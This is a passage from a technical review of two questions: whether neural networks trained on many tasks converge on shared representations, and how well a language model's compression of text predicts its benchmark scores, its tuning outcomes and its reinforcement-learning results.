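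"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence, the first of which is the number of tasks. Its Multitask Scaling Hypothesis is that fewer representations are competent for a larger number of tasks, because each task rules out some of them. Models that can do more tasks therefore have fewer possible representations. Predicting text counts as many tasks at once.

Another possible cause is model capacity. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to express it, and training is more likely to bring the large network close to it. Two large networks with different designs could then learn the same representation, where two small ones would learn different approximations.

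Finally, a large network can fit the same data in many ways. Huh and colleagues argue that networks are biased towards simple fits, and that this bias grows with network size. Their claim is close to the strong reading of compression pressure, and the evidence for it is just as uncertain.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world, where every event produces exactly one image and one text, and each image or text comes from exactly one event. Consider a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. If it learns perfectly, the inner product of its representations of observations a and b is

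log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Co-occurrence is a fact about the events, so the value is the same for images as for text. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and many pictures fit the same caption, so the condition fails outside the idealised world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their argument covers only systems trained to do well on many tasks. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

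### From fewer solutions to one

The multitask premise is true in a limited form. Adding a task to a collection never increases the number of representations good enough for every task, because any representation that works for the larger collection also works for the smaller one. The number may stay the same if the existing tasks already require everything the new one needs. The premise also requires the larger collection to contain the smaller, since three easy tasks can allow more representations than one hard task.

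Having fewer solutions does not imply that one component serves every task. If one representation is good enough for invoices and another for physics problems, a network that holds both separately is good enough for both tasks. A sufficiently wide network can therefore solve any number of tasks without sharing anything between them. For the tasks to share a representation, some further pressure has to rule out this solution, such as too few neurons, too little training data for each task, or a preference for short descriptions.

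Even a strong preference for compact representations may not lead to only one. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of the function y = |x|, seen only between −1 and 1. A network could represent this V-shaped graph with one slope shared by both sides, or as part of a triangle wave that repeats forever. Both representations are compact and fit the data exactly, but they predict different values outside that range, and further training would change them in different ways.

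*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a network that solves many tasks must encode the variables behind them. The world has a hidden state x, consisting of D numbers. The network receives t noisy observations of x, possibly transformed by a complicated function that loses no information. In each of N tasks, it must decide whether x lies on one side of a flat boundary (cᵢ·x > bᵢ). The theorem requires the network to solve every task optimally, by giving the correct probability of a "yes".

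These probabilities contain distances. If the noise makes the estimate of x uncertain by one unit, a probability of 0.84 means that the best estimate lies about one unit beyond the boundary, and 0.5 means that it lies exactly on it. Distances from enough boundaries locate a point. Write C for the table whose rows are the vectors cᵢ, scaled to length 1, p for the list of probabilities, σ for the amount of noise in one observation and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. The best estimate of x is then

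μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ[(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p) + b].

This works if there are at least as many tasks as hidden variables (N ≥ D), the boundaries' directions cover all D dimensions, and there is some noise. Without noise, an optimal network would answer every question with 0 or 1, so its answers would carry no information about distances to the boundaries. With the usual output functions, a linear probe can approximately recover μ from the internal state. When N is much larger than D and the boundaries are random, the hidden variables also occupy perpendicular directions. Vafidis and colleagues observed these patterns in small recurrent networks and in GPT-2-style transformers.

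The theorem does not guarantee that the tasks share circuits. Its formula uses only the network's answers, so it would also hold for a network with a separate circuit for every task. One could then read x from all the circuits together, even though no single component encoded it. In the terms of the survey on linear representations, the theorem concerns whether a representation forms, not whether the network uses it. It also assumes that all the tasks depend on the same few variables, which is what is in doubt for chemistry and law.

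### Corrections to the evidence for convergence

Several studies from 2026 re-examine the claim that representations converge as models improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large models can look similar by chance. For two unrelated random representations with d columns and n inputs, the similarity score CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, and in the original comparison d was up to eight times n. Depth also inflates the score. Researchers usually report the best match across all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance.

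To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image went with which caption many times, repeated the entire search for the best match each time, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely reached. The correction lowered the correlation between language-vision CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45, and the CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation was about 0.85 both before and after. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

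You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that this comparison combines two differences. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted how many links two models shared. After the same correction, this measure also rose with model capacity. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, alignment fell and the rise flattened, both locally and globally. So the convergence extends beyond small neighbourhoods, but it concerns which items are related, not how far apart they are.

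The number of items affects the score even more. The original study used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours made up about 1% of the collection and could be only loosely related to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues searched for neighbours in a collection of 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and for the single nearest neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. In a large collection, the nearest images to a photograph of a car might show other cars in the same pose, while the nearest captions to its caption might describe the same model of car in any pose. The score did not drop this way for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models, so the drop was not just a failure of the measure on large collections.

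When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement between images and text stayed stable at every dataset size. The models share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. Among recent models, alignment also levelled off as language ability rose.

This is a hard test, because a vision model and a language model receive different information about the same scene, while two language models have much more in common. But the result weakens the idea that increasing competence alone leads models to one detailed representation. Even full convergence would not show that each model's abilities depend on common components.

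### Seven tasks on one map

To find out whether the number of tasks itself brings representations closer together, one needs to vary it while keeping the world the same. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this with small transformers and a map. The world consisted of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed on a flat plane. Each city had a random identification number, and the networks never received its coordinates. They learned only from questions and answers of seven kinds:

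- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside the region enclosed by several others
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

Networks trained on a single task reached high accuracy on six of the seven tasks, but they organised the cities differently. Learning distances produced thread-like structures, learning angles produced a two-dimensional sheet, and learning compass directions produced separate clusters. In most cases, a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates, even where the rest of the geometry was very different. Excluding the one task that failed, the similarity between networks trained on different tasks, measured by CKA, was as low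 as 0.48. Even two networks trained on the same task from different random starts could differ considerably.

When Park trained networks on two tasks at once, their representations became much more alike, even between networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distances and areas and another on angles and perimeters. Average CKA between such networks rose to about 0.85 in the later layers. Adding a third task raised it further in an earlier layer but not in the later ones. Different random starts also had less effect on the representations.

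The inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe can explain little of this alignment. Park compared the same layer in networks of the same design, using 256 numbers to describe each of roughly 4,500 cities, so the similarity expected by chance is low and does not depend on the number of tasks. Every network trained on 42 million examples in total, but each task had its own million distinct examples, so networks with fewer tasks repeated theirs more often. Park attributes the alignment to the variety of tasks. That is the most likely explanation, but the difference in repetition may also have contributed.

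The experiment supports the multitask premise under very favourable conditions. All seven tasks are functions of the same two coordinates, so one obvious structure would serve them all. The tasks in real text have no such common origin, so simply having many of them may do less to align their representations.

The crossing task was the one that failed when trained alone, with the network never doing much better than guessing, yet it became learnable alongside any one of the other six. Park suggests that the companion task builds a representation of where the cities are, which the crossing task can then use. If so, one ability makes another possible, which is closer to evidence of dependence on a common component than any CKA score. It also resembles the earlier example in which neither invoices nor physics problems alone could justify an arithmetic routine. But Park did not alter the representation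 of the cities to see whether both tasks suffered. Other research has found that training on varied tasks shortens the plateaus in a transformer's loss, so a companion task might simply help the optimiser get past one of these plateaus.

### New cities learned through one task

Park then tested whether a network trained on all seven tasks could use facts learned through one task in the others. Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, and trained the network on 100,000 further examples of a single task involving them. The training also included some of the original data to keep the network from forgetting. If the network looked up a city's position in the same part of its representation for every task, and the new training stored the positions there, it should have been able to answer all seven kinds of question about Atlantis.

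Learning about the new cities through angles improved the network's performance on them in all the other tasks, but learning about them through distances helped only with distances. Transfer between two tasks tended to be better if networks trained separately on those tasks had similar geometry. Differences between the tasks therefore still mattered, even though this network had learned all seven together and formed a single, clearly visible map.

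Park also trained the network on the new cities through two tasks at once, for all 21 possible pairs. A reasonable expectation is that the result on any task should match the better of the two teachers:

improvement from tasks j and k together = the larger of the improvements from j alone and k alone.

Pairs that included distance regularly did worse than this. So besides being a poor training task itself, distance interfered with learning from a good one. A network four times as large had the same problem.

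Park trained a probe to read coordinates from the network's activity for ordinary cities and then applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the network's training had included distances than when it had not. A network that learned about Atlantis from the beginning of training located its cities as accurately as any others, so Atlantis is not inherently difficult. Park's explanation is that training on distances makes the network store new cities in directions of its activity that the other tasks do not use, even if all the tasks use the common map for old cities.

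A network can depend on one representation to produce answers while training changes other parts of it. Alternatively, the distance task may never have relied on the common map. Park describes the findings as correlational and does not identify the mechanism, and the networks had only six layers. Either way, a CKA of 0.85 and a readable map of the world did not ensure that what a network learned through one task would be available to the others.

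### Two networks that draw the same skull

Ordinary training may tend to produce duplicated and tangled components. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, and it is the hypothesis most directly opposed to convergence on shared components. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several disconnected pieces, such as separate arithmetic routines for invoices and physics. It is entangled if features that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. The ideal alternative is a unified and factored representation, with one mechanism for each regularity and no interference between mechanisms.

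Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Each image is drawn by a small network that takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. The site's software randomly changed the weights and wiring of the chosen networks to produce the next generation. The skull emerged from a long series of choices without anyone planning it, and its ancestors had become symmetric well before they looked like a face.

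Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks produce practically identical images, but their neurons behave very differently. Since the input is just a position, one can draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are mostly symmetric from an early layer on, and some correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, they are an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry of the skull appears only at the final output.

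Changing single weights gave a similar contrast. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth while the rest of the skull stays intact. In the trained network, every such change distorts the image in a meaningless way. Looking at different combinations of neurons revealed no hidden order. Low loss therefore does not guarantee reuse, even when the data contain an obvious regularity and a network of the same size could reuse structure.

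Kumar and colleagues analysed only three pictures, and each network had to learn just one. Learning a single skull puts little pressure on a network to represent the symmetry of skulls in general, so the result does not contradict the multitask premise, which predicts a unified representation only when there are many tasks. They ask what would happen if a network learned two skulls, or trillions. It might represent symmetry once, or it might accumulate more patches. The evolved network also differed in its search method, its history and the people who guided it, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. In older experiments, the same evolutionary software produced more bloated networks when it had to match a fixed target image, so aiming directly at a target may matter more than gradient descent.

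The evidence for language models is indirect. When asked how many things someone has, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have learned one general procedure or just covered more cases. GPT-3's error is also ambiguous, because a single addition routine would still give wrong totals if the network passed it the wrong numbers.

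### Replies and follow-up experiments

Later work suggests that gradient descent need not produce disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of the evolved networks but trained the remaining weights from random values, and the neurons became partly symmetric. The researchers got a similar effect without the evolved wiring by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and retraining the rest, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343.

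Do and colleagues tested the result by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision model whether the image still showed the same object. Three standard methods of removing weights left no weights that passed this test, even when the final network was the same size, so which connections remain matters more than how many. Depth also mattered, and the best number of layers differed for each picture. Training never recovered the fully orderly solution of the evolved networks, just as it never found the short solution for parity from a random start.

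*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) added a direct pressure towards regularity. A second network learns to compress the main network's activity into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network is trained both to do its task and to make its activity easy to reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly developed much more regular internal patterns while producing nearly the same picture.

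Sheppard and colleagues tried the same method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, one ordinary transformer fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. Adding the pressure towards regularity cut the median time to generalise by a factor of about 12. In this case, more compressible activity went together with a general rule. But they had to add the pressure to the objective, which suggests that ordinary training supplies too little of it. The transformer also learned only one operation, so the experiment did not test whether the same pressure would lead different abilities to share a component.

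Lehman and Stanley tested how orderly structure affects later learning. They built a network by hand to compute y = k|x|, so that both sides of the V-shaped graph depend on the same slope, and trained other networks to fit the same function in the ordinary way. They then repeatedly trained each network towards a slightly different slope and back again, using only positive values of x. For negative values, the hand-built network stayed much closer to the original function. The evolved Picbreeder networks also forgot less than networks trained to reproduce the same images. However, a jump to a very different slope could break the hand-built network's symmetry.

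In the hand-built network, one slope controls the output for both positive and negative numbers, so training on positive numbers also changes the output for negative ones, and the two sides stay consistent. In the ordinary networks, training on one side also changes the other, but in a disorderly way. Interference between abilities is therefore not enough to show that they share a useful component, because entangled representations interfere too. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the second ability changes as it would if both abilities used a common component.

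## Compression and benchmark scores

One way to test whether compression matters for the abilities of full-size language models is to compare how well many existing models compress text with their benchmark scores. This is more direct than experimenting on small networks, which cannot establish whether compression matters in full-size models. If better compression improves scores, models that compress text better should score higher. However, larger training budgets could produce the same pattern by improving compression and scores separately.

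### Thirty-one models on one line

Huang and colleagues made this comparison with 31 public models of 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were general-purpose, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. The models came from many organisations and differed in design, tokenizer and training data, whereas earlier studies had compared models from one series or successive versions of one model.

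A model can compress text it has seen before by remembering it, so Huang and colleagues collected text that was new at the time: web pages and mathematics papers from September and October 2023, and Python code from June to September. They paired each kind of text with benchmarks in the same area. Extra context makes text easier to predict, so they gave every model the same 1,900-token window, which was long enough for all the benchmark questions. They used only base models, because later tuning shifts a model away from predicting ordinary text.

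| Area | Text | Benchmarks | Correlation of average score with BPC | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 5 | −0.94 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | 98 million characters of Python | 3 | −0.94 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of papers | 4 | −0.95 | 3.1 points |
| All three | Average of the three BPC values | 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 points |

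The correlations are negative because lower bits per character (BPC) means better compression. The typical error is the root mean square distance between the models' scores and the best-fitting straight line. An error of three points is small, since rewording a prompt can shift a score by that much. In mathematics, the score predicted by the line rises by about 2.5 points for every 0.01 drop in BPC.

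The relationship also held for individual benchmarks, with correlations from −0.88 to −0.95. Huang and colleagues had not expected this, because such benchmarks are noisy. The weakest correlation was for HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which the best models scored around 84% and had little room to differ. About 3 million characters of text were enough for a stable result.

### Models that miss the line

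The mathematics figure leaves out Alibaba's three Qwen models. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on some of the benchmark problems. To check, they looked at the 20% of tokens in each problem to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even those tokens get fairly high probabilities, the problem was probably in the training data. The Qwen models assigned unusually high probabilities to these tokens in the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks and in the test problems of one.

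The three models scored between 9 and 15 points above the line. Qwen-72B and Jamba-52B, for example, compressed the mathematics papers almost equally well (0.415 and 0.417 BPC), but Qwen averaged 58.1% on the benchmarks and Jamba 42.7%. Adding the Qwen models back changes the correlation from −0.95 to −0.89. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to see how compression relates to general mathematical skill, but the Qwen models show that a developer can raise benchmark scores substantially without a matching improvement in compression.

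The coding models of another Chinese company, DeepSeek, were also consistently above the line. The smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, compressed Python to 0.316 BPC, worse than the 0.287 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Yet it scored 46.2% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, compared with Llama 2's 37.0%. It did worse than Llama 2 on DS-1000, which tests data science code, scoring 16.8% to Llama 2's 25.4%. An advantage on only some tests suggests that the training data resembled those tests. Huang and colleagues think so too, but had no reliable way to check.

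The correlation also depended on the format of the questions. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Huang and colleagues gave the models only the question and took the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability. When the prompt also included the answer options, as is usual, the correlation was markedly weaker. Yi-34B's score rose from 55.0% to 76.4%, while Falcon-7B's fell from 41.9% to 27.7%, not far above guessing. Huang and colleagues treat the large gains as possible overfitting to multiple-choice tests. Choosing between lettered options may also be a skill that has little to do with compressing web pages.

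### Different texts, different rankings

Huang and colleagues then compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, and knowledge scores with the compression of code. Both correlations were clearly weaker than when the text and benchmark came from the same area. They are about −0.79 for mathematics scores and web pages (again without Qwen) and −0.83 for knowledge scores and code, calculated from the scores the paper lists for each model.

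Llama 2 70B compressed web pages much better than Yi-34B, at 0.527 bits per character to Yi's 0.572. Yi compressed mathematics papers slightly better, at 0.421 to Llama 2's 0.429, and had a higher average score in mathematics, at 45.3% to Llama 2's 40.4%.

A single compression ability cannot easily produce this pattern. If one factor were behind all the measures, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings, and no loading can exceed 1. Among the 16 general-purpose models other than Qwen, and ignoring signs, the correlations are:

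- mathematics scores with compression of mathematics papers: 0.97
- mathematics scores with compression of web pages: 0.79
- knowledge scores with compression of web pages: 0.94

The correlation of 0.97 requires mathematics scores to have a loading of at least 0.97. Compression of web pages can then have a loading of at most 0.79/0.97, or about 0.82, so its correlation with any other measure could not exceed 0.82. But its correlation with knowledge scores is 0.94. Sixteen models are too few for precise estimates, but the gap is large. Compressing a particular kind of text seems to have something in common with ability in that area, beyond what all the measures share.

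They all still have much in common. A correlation of 0.79 means that compression of ordinary web pages accounts for 63% of the variance in mathematics scores. This is consistent with models having some structure that is shared across areas and some that is specific to each. A related result also supports this view. When models solved mathematical word problems by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than compression of either kind of text alone.

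*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) later tested 52 models on a wider range of text, with five collections that included English web pages, Chinese web pages and code. Meta's Llama 3 series ranked second of 11 series on code and third on English documents, but last on Chinese web pages. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked first on both English collections and eighth on code.

These rankings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the measure depends heavily on the tokenizer. Yuan and colleagues define information capacity as

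IC = (S − L + b) / log₂ N

where S is the average size of a token's text in bits before compression, L is the prediction loss in bits per token, b is a constant chosen for each collection, and N is the number of arithmetic operations per token. S varied by 2.59 bits across recent models on mixed text, while L varied by only 0.33 bits among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Information capacity therefore mainly measures how much text a tokenizer fits into each token, and the two correlated at more than 0.98. A tokenizer designed mostly for English splits Chinese into many small pieces, which lowers a model's rank on Chinese text however well it predicts.

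Dividing the loss by the length of the text, as BPC does, gives a different order:

| Model | Information capacity | Bits per byte of text |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.229 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.205 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.178 | 0.687 |

GLM-4-9B has the highest information capacity of the three but compresses the text least. Yuan and colleagues also take the link between compression and ability from Huang and colleagues without testing it against benchmark scores, so their study does not independently confirm it.

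### Newer code models and the shape of the curve

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the original method to several newer code models and found no clear relationship between BPC and average score, unlike the linear relationship found earlier for coding.

They attribute the problem to the benchmark scores rather than to the compression explanation. A base model often writes its answer in a form that the scoring software can't read, or fills a function with a placeholder such as "todo". Some developers also add question-and-answer data to pretraining, which raises their models' scores on tests in that style. Both effects change a model's score without changing what it has learned about programming.

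Xuyang and colleagues therefore briefly trained every model on answer formats before testing it. The 4,995 training examples were laid out like the benchmark questions and came from sources that the models had probably already trained on. Training stopped when no more than 1% of a model's answers on a trial benchmark were empty, or after four passes through the examples. One small model, StarCoder2-3B, went from 136 empty answers to one. The tests were also broader than before, with tasks in writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in many programming languages. Xuyang and colleagues measured BPC on 17 million characters of code from projects created between May and November 2024.

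After this preparation, the relationship returned in a different form. The logarithm of the combined score C was close to a straight line in BPC, with a correlation of −0.956:

log C = a − b × BPC, so C = A × e^(−b × BPC)

where the second form uses natural logarithms and A is e to the power a. Xuyang and colleagues call this relationship logarithmic, but the score itself grows exponentially as BPC falls. Each equal reduction in BPC multiplies the score by the same factor. If lowering BPC by 0.05 raises a score from 20% to 25%, the next 0.05 raises it to about 31%, and the next to about 39%. This can't go on for ever, because no score can exceed 100%. An S-shaped curve would be more plausible over a wide enough range.

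In support of the logarithm, Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.115 for a straight line through the scores and 0.057 for one through their logarithms. They do not state that the two errors are on the same scale, and they probably are not. If scores run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.115 means 11.5 percentage points at any level, whereas an error in the logarithm is proportional to the score. An error of 0.057 is about 6% of the score with natural logarithms (2.3 points for a model that scores 40%) and about 14% with base-10 logarithms (5.6 points). The logarithmic fit may well be better, but one can't conclude that it is twice as good. A fair comparison would convert its predictions back into scores and measure both errors in points.

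Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found a straight line because its models lay on a nearly straight part of the curve. An exponential curve has no such part, since it bends by the same proportion over any two intervals of the same width. A simpler explanation is that the older data fit both shapes about equally well. Taking logarithms of the coding scores that Huang and colleagues list changes the correlation only from −0.937 to −0.940.

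The fit was also worse for each type of task than for all of them combined. It was poor for SQL, a language for querying databases, probably because most of the models had trained mainly on Python. On one benchmark covering many programming languages, compression and scores were barely related. The smaller of two OpenCoder models did much better on it than the larger one, solely because of its results in C and C++. So even "coding" may be too broad a category for one measure of compression to predict scores on every task in it.

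The correlation returned after a little format training, which supports the idea that compression tracks underlying ability and that raw scores can obscure that ability. But Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, so the fit may be close partly because of that choice.

### Text prediction as a factor of its own

Huang and colleagues averaged benchmark scores within an area and compared the averages with BPC. Another approach is to include text prediction among the tests in a factor analysis and see which other tests it groups with. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, with 29 models and 27 tasks. Three of the tasks measured how many bits per byte a model needed for a body of text: everyday English from around the world, tweets, and a large mixed collection called the Pile.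 A fourth tested knowledge of grammar.

These four tasks formed a factor of their own, with loadings from 0.80 to 1.00, separate from a comprehension factor and a reasoning factor. If compression and ability were the same thing, the four tasks should have loaded across the factors for the other 23. The three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance. A second method of analysis, better suited to small samples, also grouped the four tasks together.

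The three factors were not closely correlated. Text prediction correlated with comprehension at 0.43 and with reasoning at 0.22. The 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Burnell and colleagues describe all three factors as moderately correlated, which is accurate for text prediction and comprehension but overstates the correlation between text prediction and reasoning.

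Instruction tuning may partly explain the difference from Huang and colleagues' result, but it can't be the main reason. Eight of the 29 models had received it, and it was correlated with worse text prediction (−0.50) and better reasoning (0.44), which would hide a positive relationship among base models. But in the factor scores that Burnell and colleagues list for the other 21 models, text prediction still has correlations of only about 0.40 with comprehension and 0.28 with reasoning.

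Other differences probably matter more. Almost all of those 21 models were poor at reasoning, so there was little variation for text prediction to explain. Huang and colleagues chose well-trained models, and they warn that their result may not apply before an ability has emerged. The earlier study also used texts and tests from different areas, and skill at predicting tweets has little to do with solving mathematical problems. GPT-NeoX and GPT-J, which ranked first and second on the text prediction factor, had the advantage of having trained on the Pile itself. Both were below average at comprehension and reasoning.

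Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and the statistical fit poor. Their result is still a reason not to treat a model's loss on whatever text is convenient as a measure of general ability.

### Equal loss with unequal ability

Two models can have the same loss and very different benchmark scores, because loss is an average of surprise, while benchmarks often count correct answers. Suppose two models are tested on ten problems, and the total surprise of the ten correct answers is 20 bits for both. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits of surprise each. Model B gives nine correct answers a probability of 1 and the tenth a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits.

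With one attempt at each problem, A solves 2.5 problems on average and B solves nine. With 16 attempts at each, A averages 9.9 and B still solves nine. Two models with equal code lengths can therefore get very different scores, and which one scores higher depends on how many attempts the test allows. A related idea in recent theory is coverage, the amount of probability a model gives to good answers. According to Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage determines how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

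Models that make identical predictions can also differ in their internal structure. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested this with sentences from artificial grammars, for which the lowest possible loss can be calculated. The networks learned to fill in a missing token instead of predicting the next one. A simple classifier then used each network's internal activity to identify grammatical categories that the text never stated.

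They compared a network trained in the ordinary way, a network trained to reach the same loss while making its activity less useful for the classifier, and a hypothetical lookup table whose internal activity is the list of correct probabilities for the missing token.

| Network | Prediction loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training against the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
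| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest loss that any model can have, but it did worst on both tasks. This is an empirical example of the earlier objection that a giant table could predict perfectly without a reusable model of the world. Liu and colleagues also found that, depending on the data, larger networks scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Networks kept improving at the tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

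If the loss doesn't explain these differences, something else about the solutions must. Liu and colleagues propose flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Near a minimum, adding random noise of variance s² to every parameter raises the loss by about

½ × s² × (the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the parameters).

This sum was 8.0 for an ordinary network and 19.3 for one trained against the tasks, so the same noise would do about 2.4 times as much damage to the second network. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with very small steps, gradient descent keeps moving towards flatter solutions after it has reached the lowest loss. This movement comes from the random choice of training examples.

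They also work through an example in which the flattest solution is the useful one. The text has equal numbers of left and right brackets, with one bracket hidden. A network can identify the hidden bracket by counting both kinds and taking the difference, which needs only two neurons. It can also combine many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions have zero loss, but the counting solution is flatter and also works on strings with unequal numbers of brackets, which the network has never seen.

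This is relevant to the strong reading of compression pressure, because flat solutions take fewer bits to describe in Urdshals and colleagues' volume-based code. In these experiments, ordinary training tended to find flat solutions among those with equal loss, and these solutions were more useful for other tasks. If the same is true of large language models, part of the benefit of pretraining comes from the network's description length, which BPC does not measure. But the experiments used simple artificial data and networks that had almost reached the lowest possible loss. Large language models are probably far from that point, and nobody knows how much flatness contributes to their abilities.

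### Loss and reinforcement learning

Developers now train models much more after pretraining than they did when Huang and colleagues ran their tests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The models people use have usually gone through several such stages, so the practical question is whether how well the base model compresses text predicts the final model's ability.

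Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where they could control every stage. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them briefly on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and summarised the results as

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

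Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the expected score when C equals a reference amount C₀, and g gives the points gained for each tenfold increase in C.

Models with a lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation (ignoring the sign) was 0.93 at the smallest reference amount and 0.99 at the largest. The loss predicted these final scores better than the scores before reinforcement learning, when weaknesses in the models' answers may have hidden some of what they had learned. The rate of improvement depended mostly on the number of pretraining tokens. All the models used the same tokens and the same kind of text, so BPC would have ranked them the same way as the loss.

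Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language. They took 14 versions of a model with 1 billion parameters, saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and trained each further on mathematical problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss then scored higher. But all 14 came from one training run, in which the loss falls as the model sees more text, so anything else that improved steadily during that run would have predicted the scores too.

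The choice of score mattered here too. Reinforcement learning raised the share of chess puzzles that models solved on a single attempt. For all but the smallest models, it hardly changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it. More pretraining often improved this second measure more than reinforcement learning did. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes shifted a model towards a correct move it had almost ruled out, but it also strengthened the model's preference for some wrong moves it already favoured.

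*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses a different predictor, the base model's success rate over several attempts, and finds that a higher rate generally goes with a higher success rate after reinforcement learning. This predictor measures the relevant ability directly, while the loss also depends on everything else in the text. Neither study compares base models from different developers, as Huang and colleagues did, so it is still unknown whether BPC would predict how those models rank after each developer's own reinforcement learning.

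Tuning can move a model's compression and its abilities in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues found that the tuned versions of recent models compressed ordinary text worse than their base models did. For Seed-OSS, a model with 36 billion parameters, information capacity fell from 0.176 to 0.160. Both versions used the same tokenizer and amount of computation, so the drop, equivalent to about 0.6 bits per token, comes entirely from worse prediction. The loss of the Qwen3 base models rises by about 0.5 bits per token between the 14-billion-parameter version and the 1.7-billion-parameter one, but it is implausible that tuning reduced Seed-OSS's abilities by that much. The tuned models people use are therefore poor subjects for a compression test, and many developers do not release the base models behind them.

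*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (October 2026) reports an experiment that deliberately changed the loss by continuing to give models some of their original pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This lowered the loss on new text of that kind in all eight configurations, but usually hurt reasoning performance. In one of the exceptions, the loss fell from 2.570 to 2.542 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the average benchmark score rose slightly, from 41.7% to 42.1%. The usual result is what one would expect if general text and reasoning problems compete for a limited amount of training. It does not contradict the correlation among base models, but it shows that lowering the loss need not raise the scores developers care about.

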